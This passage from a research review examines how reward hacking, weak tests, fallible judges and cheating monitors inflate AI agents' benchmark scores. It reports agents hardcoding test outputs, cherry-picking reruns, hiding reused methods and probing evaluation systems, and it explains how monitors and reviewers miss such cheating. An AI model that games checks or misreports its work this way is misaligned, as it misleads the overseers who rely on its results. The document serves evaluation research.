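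Unlike the other three effects, confusion among auditors doesn't always inflate a score. An auditor who mistakes a clever solution for a hack wrongly lowers it. But unearned passes count toward a score unless an auditor catches them, so each one missed still inflates it.

### SpecBench: visible tests and real use

SpecBench measures how far visible tests can mislead on large programming projects. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to a complete operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine several.

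In the database-building task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter results. A held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the "reward hacking gap".

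Across roughly 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests was larger on tasks that need more code. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. That trend adds up to about 50 points between the JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines, and the kernel, which takes about 110,000. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

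The trend is loose, with code length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues note that some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide neatly into independent parts. The 27 points also describe the worst runs rather than typical ones, although the average gap grew with length too.

Longer programs are harder to write, but in SpecBench the visible tests also cover them less thoroughly. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test for every 96 lines. The long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or one for every 844. So we can't tell from the trend how much of the gap comes from harder work and how much from weaker checking.

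A smaller experiment helps separate the two. Zhao and colleagues kept the tasks and held-out tests the same but added visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so weak checking had been most of the problem there. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, presumably because the agents couldn't get the features to work together even when they could see tests for that.

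On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. They matched the stronger models on the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. In Cursor's results, the newer and stronger Claude models had the larger overstatement, but Cursor measured the effect of looking up answers, which a more capable model may do better. The SpecBench gap mostly reflects what a model failed to build, and weaker models leave more unbuilt.

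### Cheating or poor engineering?

Some of the SpecBench gap comes from unmistakable cheating. On the C compiler task, Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test program, then stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted as a compiler looked up each test program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

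Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program managing the run, chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the genuine compiler was lost.

But deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate hacking. (This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth nine points.)

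Combining features is also harder than using them one at a time, so some gap is likely even with careful, honest work. If each feature has a 10% chance of failing when combined with others, and the failures are independent, a test that combines five features will pass 59% of the time.

A gap between visible and held-out test scores can appear without anyone gaming SpecBench's tests. Opus 4.6 built a compiler under human supervision, and its developers never optimised it for SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs.

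The 27 points are therefore better treated as evidence of weak verifiers than as a measure of cheating, and the name "reward hacking gap" is misleading. A database that fails on ordinary queries doesn't work, whatever the agent intended, and the visible score didn't reveal the failure. The agent's intent still matters for choosing a remedy, because forbidding cheating won't help an agent that is trying honestly but is bad at fitting the parts of a program together.

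### Passing the tests and failing the review

METR has twice compared automatic test results with human judgements of the same code. For its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

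Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about how often a passing patch is unusable. Even if half of all passing patches were usable, all four would be rejected one time in 16.

Three of the four rejected patches did what the task asked, but none included adequate tests, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. Cheating doesn't explain these results, because the model couldn't see the tests used to score it and METR excluded runs in which the model had found the human solution online.

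The second comparison, in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, so expert review is evidently an imperfect check too.

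METR divided the models' merge rates by that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks scored 50%. Before this adjustment, the models' average score was 35 percentage points higher by automatic tests than by maintainers' decisions. After it, the difference was still 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

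Not all of these rejections mean that the pass was unearned. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and those passes were unearned by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those passes were earned if a SWE-bench score means that a model can fix bugs, but not if it means that a model can deliver patches a project will accept. The same tests cover a smaller share of the requirements under the second reading.

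Small differences in style don't account for the whole gap. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still about half those from the automatic tests.

The choice of verifier makes an even bigger difference to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged success and about eight minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that the difference is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the curve has to extend beyond them.

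These results don't show the limit of what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write tidier code. METR found some signs that the gap was growing over time, but those signs disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

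### Are agents weaker where checking is expensive?

The overstatement would be even greater if models had less real ability at the tasks that are hardest to check. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives some evidence that they do. METR assessed the most capable agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding programs or finding security flaws, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

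METR also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. It describes its count of these runs as a minimum. So even an impressive success on a long task needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of skill.

The usual explanation for the uneven abilities is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell good results from bad ones. This would make benchmarks misleading even without cheating. In a METR post on the limits of time horizons, one of the method's creators points out that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work. The writer adds that some hard-to-verify tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, since a person would otherwise have to find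 its mistakes.

However, an analysis of METR's own tasks found little support for this explanation or for several others. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can check its own score with little effort and whether the task resembles common training tasks. The analyst then compared these features with how much better or worse four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did on each task than their time-horizon curves predicted from the task's length.

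The analysis found no clear evidence that models are much better at work they can easily check. If they were, they should have beaten the prediction on those tasks. Only one feature, whether known methods were enough to solve the task, reached statistical significance in the expected direction, and it did so just barely, on one of three measures.

This is a reason to doubt any simple account of where agents are strong, but it is only weak evidence that verification makes no difference. The margins of error were wide, and a model judged each feature with a yes or no. Cheating may also have hidden a real pattern, because METR counts a cheated run as a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly. Every task in the analysis can be graded by a program, so the analysis compared tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are only slightly harder to check. The analyst still believes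 that agents are much stronger at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that the difference is larger outside METR's tasks.

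## Research and other work that has no answer key

No program can grade a research paper the way a test suite grades a patch, so somebody has to read it and decide how good it is. The reader's evidence is mostly the model's own account of its work. A model can therefore get a better grade by doing better research or by describing weak research more persuasively.

### Judging without a reference answer

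Evaluators often use a language model as the judge. These judges can be strict when given the correct answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's marks with human ones on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%, or about 3% of all the answers people rejected. As a result, the judge gave GPT-4o a lower score (62%) than people did (72%).

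Without a reference answer, judges tend to make the opposite error and over-credit wrong answers, according to a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Presumably a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct relies more on how it reads. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) lists known biases of this kind, including biases towards longer answers and the judge's own writing. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove an error they all share.

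Even a low error rate in judging matters in research, because good results are rare. Suppose a model correctly answers 5% of a set of research questions. A judge as strict as the one in *Beyond Case Law* would pass 85% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones, so 42% of the answers it passed would be bad. If the judge passed 20% of the bad answers instead, that share would rise to 82%.

A good explanation can mislead people too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have bugs. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable reported using differed from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. Asking the model about its conduct doesn't help much either,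 since AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Four faults in a write-up

Fable's numbers are an example of fabrication, which means reporting something that didn't happen. A reader can expose it by comparing the report with the code or the logs.

Selective reporting is harder to spot because every number in the report may be true. The model leaves out results that would have changed the reader's mind, so the reader needs a record of everything the model tried.

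A model can also solve an easier problem than the one it was given and present the result as an answer to the original. A reader who knows the field may notice, but someone who only checks that the result is correct will not.

A model can also make an honest error, reporting everything it did but drawing the wrong conclusion. Finding the mistake takes expertise, and searching the transcript for signs of cheating won't help. If the reviewer misses it, the model still gets a pass it didn't earn.

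### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that involved both selective reporting and an easier problem. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They were asked to invent a new way of training an existing model further and to beat a strong baseline with it. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

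On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that didn't come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so selecting the good runs makes even a useless method look better. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward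 hacking, since both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. They don't settle how much of it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Researchers can also use reruns properly, by averaging them. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable's attempt to break a speed record for training an image classifier. The researchers ran the solution 200 times, and a human audit separated the real speedup from the gaming, some of which Fable seems to have done unknowingly. The real speedup came from a technique Fable found, which cut the training time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828.

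Epoch AI had also asked for a *new* method, and novelty is harder to measure than speed. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely mentioned earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned this, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A reader who trusted its write-up would have credited Astra with inventing a method that it had mostly remembered.

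Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, has so far used only one human method, so the percentages could be quite different for another. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found little novelty in a larger sample. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the best of three solutions for each combination of model and research task, 252 in all. After people reviewed the results, only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole than to find a new approach that worked.

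### Two rejected papers

InnovationEval had a benchmark score to start from, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without one. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU time and web access.

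An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper. This is a much better check than usual, because the authors had spent months on the same question and the agent couldn't find their results online. The two papers graded this way received 2 and 1 out of 6, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject".

The agents handled the engineering well, including running hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on ideas too quickly. The agent working on the detector discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work instead. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

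Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw output and all the code they committed, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught every case. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. But the agents reported their negative results openly, and had dropped claims that were more marketable to do so.

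A weaker verifier could still have passed the papers. An AI reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing subagent, however, never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. That doesn't show it could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

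The reasons for a rejection are more informative than the rejection itself. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a fault for the wrong reason. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts but listed the most serious ones alongside numerous minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

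Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the verdicts were so negative that a modest bias probably wouldn't have changed them. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failings.

Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

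### Can models recognise good research?

If models can't judge research well, using them to review other models' work will let bad results through. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. A choice counted as correct if it matched the one experienced safety researchers preferred.

Building TASTE first required finding proposals on which researchers agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards among judgements that researchers felt strongly about. TASTE includes only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, so its cases are relatively clear, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

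The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so general progress in AI had evidently not brought better judgement on this test.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

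These results may understate what models can do with more effort. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and had no web search. The researchers' judgments may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. *TastyBench* used a more objective standard and found that models were bad at predicting how quickly a paper gathers citations. But its researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research too.

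### Is AI safety research a special case?

AISI argues that successful cheating is especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. In most fields a false result wastes time and money, but a false finding that a model is safe could persuade people to give a dangerous model more freedom, and they might not discover the mistake until the model did harm.

But parts of safety research do have measurable outcomes. Among the projects that Kirgis and colleagues list is one by Wen and others, in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The trained model's performance gives each method a score. Evaluators can also measure how often a monitor catches cheating that people have already identified. In both cases, though, the score leaves part of the safety question open:

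| Research task | What can be measured | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising a strong model with a weaker one | Performance on tasks with known answers | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answer |
| Building a monitor for cheating | Detection rate on known examples | How much unfamiliar cheating it misses |
| Detecting deception | Whether a model's statements are false | Whether it believed them and meant to mislead |
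| Forecasting the risks of future AI | Very little until the systems exist | Most of the forecast |
| Choosing what to research | Agreement with experts | Whether the experts are right |

Baig and colleagues name deception and forecasting as areas where progress is hard to verify. An agent that cheats on the first two tasks could be caught when somebody reruns its method on new examples, but there may be nothing to rerun for the last three.

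AISI's argument is about how much damage cheating does, so it doesn't depend on models cheating more on safety research than on other tasks. There is little evidence on whether they do. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked without an answer key and didn't cheat in any significant way, while Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat and inflated their score. A numerical target may give a model something to game, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

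Honest mistakes may be just as dangerous. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study presented negative results from small experiments as substantive findings. In safety research, a negative result is often the reassuring one, because it means that researchers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and an agent tests it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that the agent sees no misbehaviour. It could then truthfully report that the model behaved well in every test.

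For now, people judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer*. It warns that faster AI research could outpace efforts to assess risks and test safety measures. If agents produce more safety research than people have time to examine, more of its mistakes will go unnoticed.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a much stronger verifier. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

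On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release.

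Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume what it was supposed to show.

Proof checkers are programs, so they could have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found several in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The community used it to check Alpöge's proof.

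Formal checking deals with three of the four faults in a write-up. Made-up steps and honest mistakes both fail the check. Selective reporting doesn't matter, because a proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it. But the check doesn't establish whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so a model could still pass by proving something easier.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example of a theorem stated wrongly. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A careless version that allows zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A misstatement that makes the theorem true but easier is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

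OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper came with checked code could wrongly assume that the code covers the main result.

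This risk was lower for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

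Other theorems need far more human checking. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the fact that a proof existed was by far the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly.

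## Checking a pass after the run

Most capability tests have nothing like Lean's proof checker, so an evaluator who doubts a pass has to look at how the model got it. Nobody can read everything, since even Kouremetis' fairly small study on Cybench produced about 168,000 messages. Evaluators therefore use a quick filter, such as a monitor, to pick out suspicious runs for people to read. Both the filter and the readers make mistakes, so a finding of no cheating can be strong or very weak evidence that none occurred.

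### Scores that look too good

When a task has an open-ended score, such as the speed of a program, successful cheating often gives a result that honest work couldn't reach. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the evaluators looked for unusually high scores among o3's runs on RE-Bench and read those runs by hand. They found cheating in three groups of tasks. When they then read every o3 run in those groups, they found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced a high score.

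Missing a failed attempt to cheat doesn't matter much when correcting a score, because the attempt didn't raise it. A bigger limitation is that the method works only if cheating can push a score above what an honest solution would get. Many HCAST tasks are graded pass or fail, so a cheated pass looks the same as an honest one. For those tasks, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor to read the model's outputs and report suspected cheating.

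METR then tried both methods on one set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor also found two that the search for high scores missed, and the search found one that the monitor missed.

The overlap between the monitor and the search gives a rough idea of how many cases both missed. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the search found. If it catches two thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of six, one more than the two methods found together. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch on one visit and checking what share of the next catch is marked. But the calculation assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. Blatant cheating is probably easier for both to spot, which would make the true total higher than six. Five cases are also too few for a precise estimate.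 METR, which calls its monitor crude, concludes only that it may have undercounted significantly.

### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

*EvilGenie* (November 2025) compared three detectors on the same runs. Its 154 problems come from programming contests, and the agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent worked in a folder that held the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit both. The benchmark held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. One detector ran these held-out tests, another looked for changes to the test files, and the third gave judging models the problem and the final solution. The researchers then reviewed 27 suspicious runs by hand.

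Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were cheats. Three were heuristics, rules of thumb that worked on the visible tests without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. So only half of the solutions that failed a held-out test were cheats. This matters less for a capability score, because the other seven hadn't fully solved the task either.

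Held-out tests can also miss bad work. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

The file check raised six alarms, all for Gemini CLI, and none involved an unearned pass. Five times the agent deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. Once it removed the time limit from the script, but its solution passed the original script too. A file check also can't detect an agent that writes the expected answers into its own solution, which was the more common way to cheat.

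The judging models did best. On 290 submissions to clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. On 18 submissions to the badly specified problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cheats. Overall, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions and missed 16.7% of the cheats.

However, *EvilGenie* spot-checked only some of the runs that no detector had flagged and treated the rest as clean, so any cheating in the rest counted as honest work. If a detector has "no known cheating missed", that means only that the other detectors didn't catch any cheating it had missed.

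Contest solutions are also short and easy to judge. *EvilGenie* compares its results with METR's monitoring of GPT-5 on longer tasks, where the monitor missed the same share of cheating runs (16.7%) but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs.

Long transcripts are harder to judge. Kouremetis used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, read several hundred transcripts by hand, and found that the judge missed more cheating when a transcript had more than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111. Kouremetis therefore added a program that checked transcripts for fixed patterns, such as a web search containing the name of the original hacking competition.

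The pattern search catches things the judge misses, but it doesn't account for context. A command that reads a flag file is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine, but legitimate if it is part of an attack on the target. The judge therefore rechecked the cases where the pattern search disagreed with it, and a person settled the remaining ones.

This thorough search is one reason Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, while an earlier audit of Cybench found it in 3.4%. Kouremetis also ran the models without telling them not to cheat, and counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating. That includes passes where the model looked for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself, so some of the passes counted as cheated may have been earned.

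### How far human reviewers agree

These error rates are all calculated as if the human verdict were correct. Luo and colleagues tested that assumption on a small scale when they audited passes for Scale AI. Two team members independently labelled 39 passes. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%). When they also had to say whether an unearned pass involved deliberate cheating, they agreed in 31 cases (79%).

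Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.25 for the two-way labels and 0.54 for the three-way labels. The two-way value is low despite 87% agreement mostly because nearly all the passes in the sample were labelled "unearned". The published figures imply that both reviewers called 33 passes unearned and one legitimate, and disagreed about the other five. Two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree 83% of the time, which leaves little room to do better. The three-way labels were spread more evenly, so chance agreement was only about 55%.

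Scale AI's judging models matched the reviewers in all 31 cases where the reviewers agreed, but only one of those cases was a legitimate pass. This is good evidence that the models recognise clear unearned passes, but almost no evidence about how often they wrongly flag legitimate ones. The comparison also leaves out the eight passes on which the reviewers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to judge.

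The judges treat each pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it, which gives some protection against false alarms. Disagreement between the first and second judges changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

Whenever the two reviewers disagreed, the same one was harsher, which suggests that they had different standards. If cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, as NIST holds, reviewers who understand that intent differently can read the same transcript accurately and still label it differently. In one METR coding task, for example, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating but admits that the label is debatable when there was no answer to read.

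A person can easily recognise some cheating because the model describes its plan. METR found that in other cases the reviewer has to know the task well and read the code closely. METR expects it may eventually lose confidence in its own manual reviews.

### AISI's study of attempted cheating

AISI's July 2026 study covers its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must find a flag hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, but only within set rules and against a defined target. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. The models included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

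A monitor read each transcript, including the reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labelled the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI describes the rates it reports as lower bounds.

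Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. They commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer, and sometimes did more than one of these in a single run. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

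**Asking the model.** AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model reported the action accurately, it often said the action was allowed. Asking "what did you do?" may therefore reveal more than asking "did you cheat?", but an evaluator can't rely on either answer.

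METR had similarly mixed results with o3. After o3 planned one cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Asking a model is therefore useful when it confesses, but a denial does little to show that the pass was legitimate.

**Reading the reasoning.** Many models write out reasoning before they act, and it sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to find such plans, and OpenAI ran it on the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI returned the 15 cases with the highest scores and ten random cases from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. So its highest scores were reliable, but ten random cases are too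 few to show how much it missed. Even if none of the ten involved cheating, a quarter of the cases outside the top 15 could have.

AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions AISI classed as cheating. When a model's reasoning did address whether an action would be cheating, the model sometimes took the action anyway.

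These results are compatible, because a model's written reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it. METR (2025) tested models that had been given clues to the answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one. Planning an elaborate exploit also requires such reasoning, but searching the web for a solution requires hardly any. A web search does show up clearly in the record of actions, so each kind of evidence can reveal some cheating that the other misses.

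### What AISI can say about its published results

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts from all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in those results.

AISI's claim is stronger than one based on a monitor alone, because people read transcripts and looked specifically for cheating. Readers can take it as assurance that AISI did not knowingly count a cheated pass as evidence of skill, but the reviewers may have missed some cheating. AISI doesn't publish their error rate or say what fraction of the passes they read, so readers can't use the claim to calculate a limit such as "at most 2% of passes were unearned".

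The claim also covers only cheating, so it could be true even if a model had learned a solution in training or guessed a flag. After AISI removes a cheated pass, it still has to decide how to score the attempt. The same kind of choice moved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to 270.

AISI expects manual review and monitors to become less effective as models improve. It also warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to check their results.

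### Estimating the real number from an imperfect monitor

An evaluator who knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them. Suppose cheating is the only source of unearned passes, and u is the unearned share. The monitor catches a fraction s of the cheated passes and wrongly flags a fraction w of the honest ones. Then:

flagged share = su + w(1 − u)

Solving for u gives:

u = (flagged share − w) / (s − w)

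If a monitor flags 12% of passes, catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes, then u, the share of passes that were cheated, is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 passes, about 93 were cheated. The monitor flags about 75 of those, along with about 45 honest passes.

Suppose the model passed 60% of the tasks. Since 90.7% of those passes were legitimate, it solved about 54.4% of the tasks without cheating. If it had never cheated, it would have scored between 54.4% and 60%, depending on how many of the cheated tasks it could have solved.

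The monitor in this example misses a fifth of the cheating, yet the 12% it flags is more than the true share. So a monitor's raw flag rate is a lower bound on cheating only if the monitor raises few false alarms, which is why AISI's work on reducing them matters.

The estimate is also sensitive to both error rates. With 12% of passes flagged, it changes like this:

| Share of cheating caught | 2% of honest passes flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
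|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |

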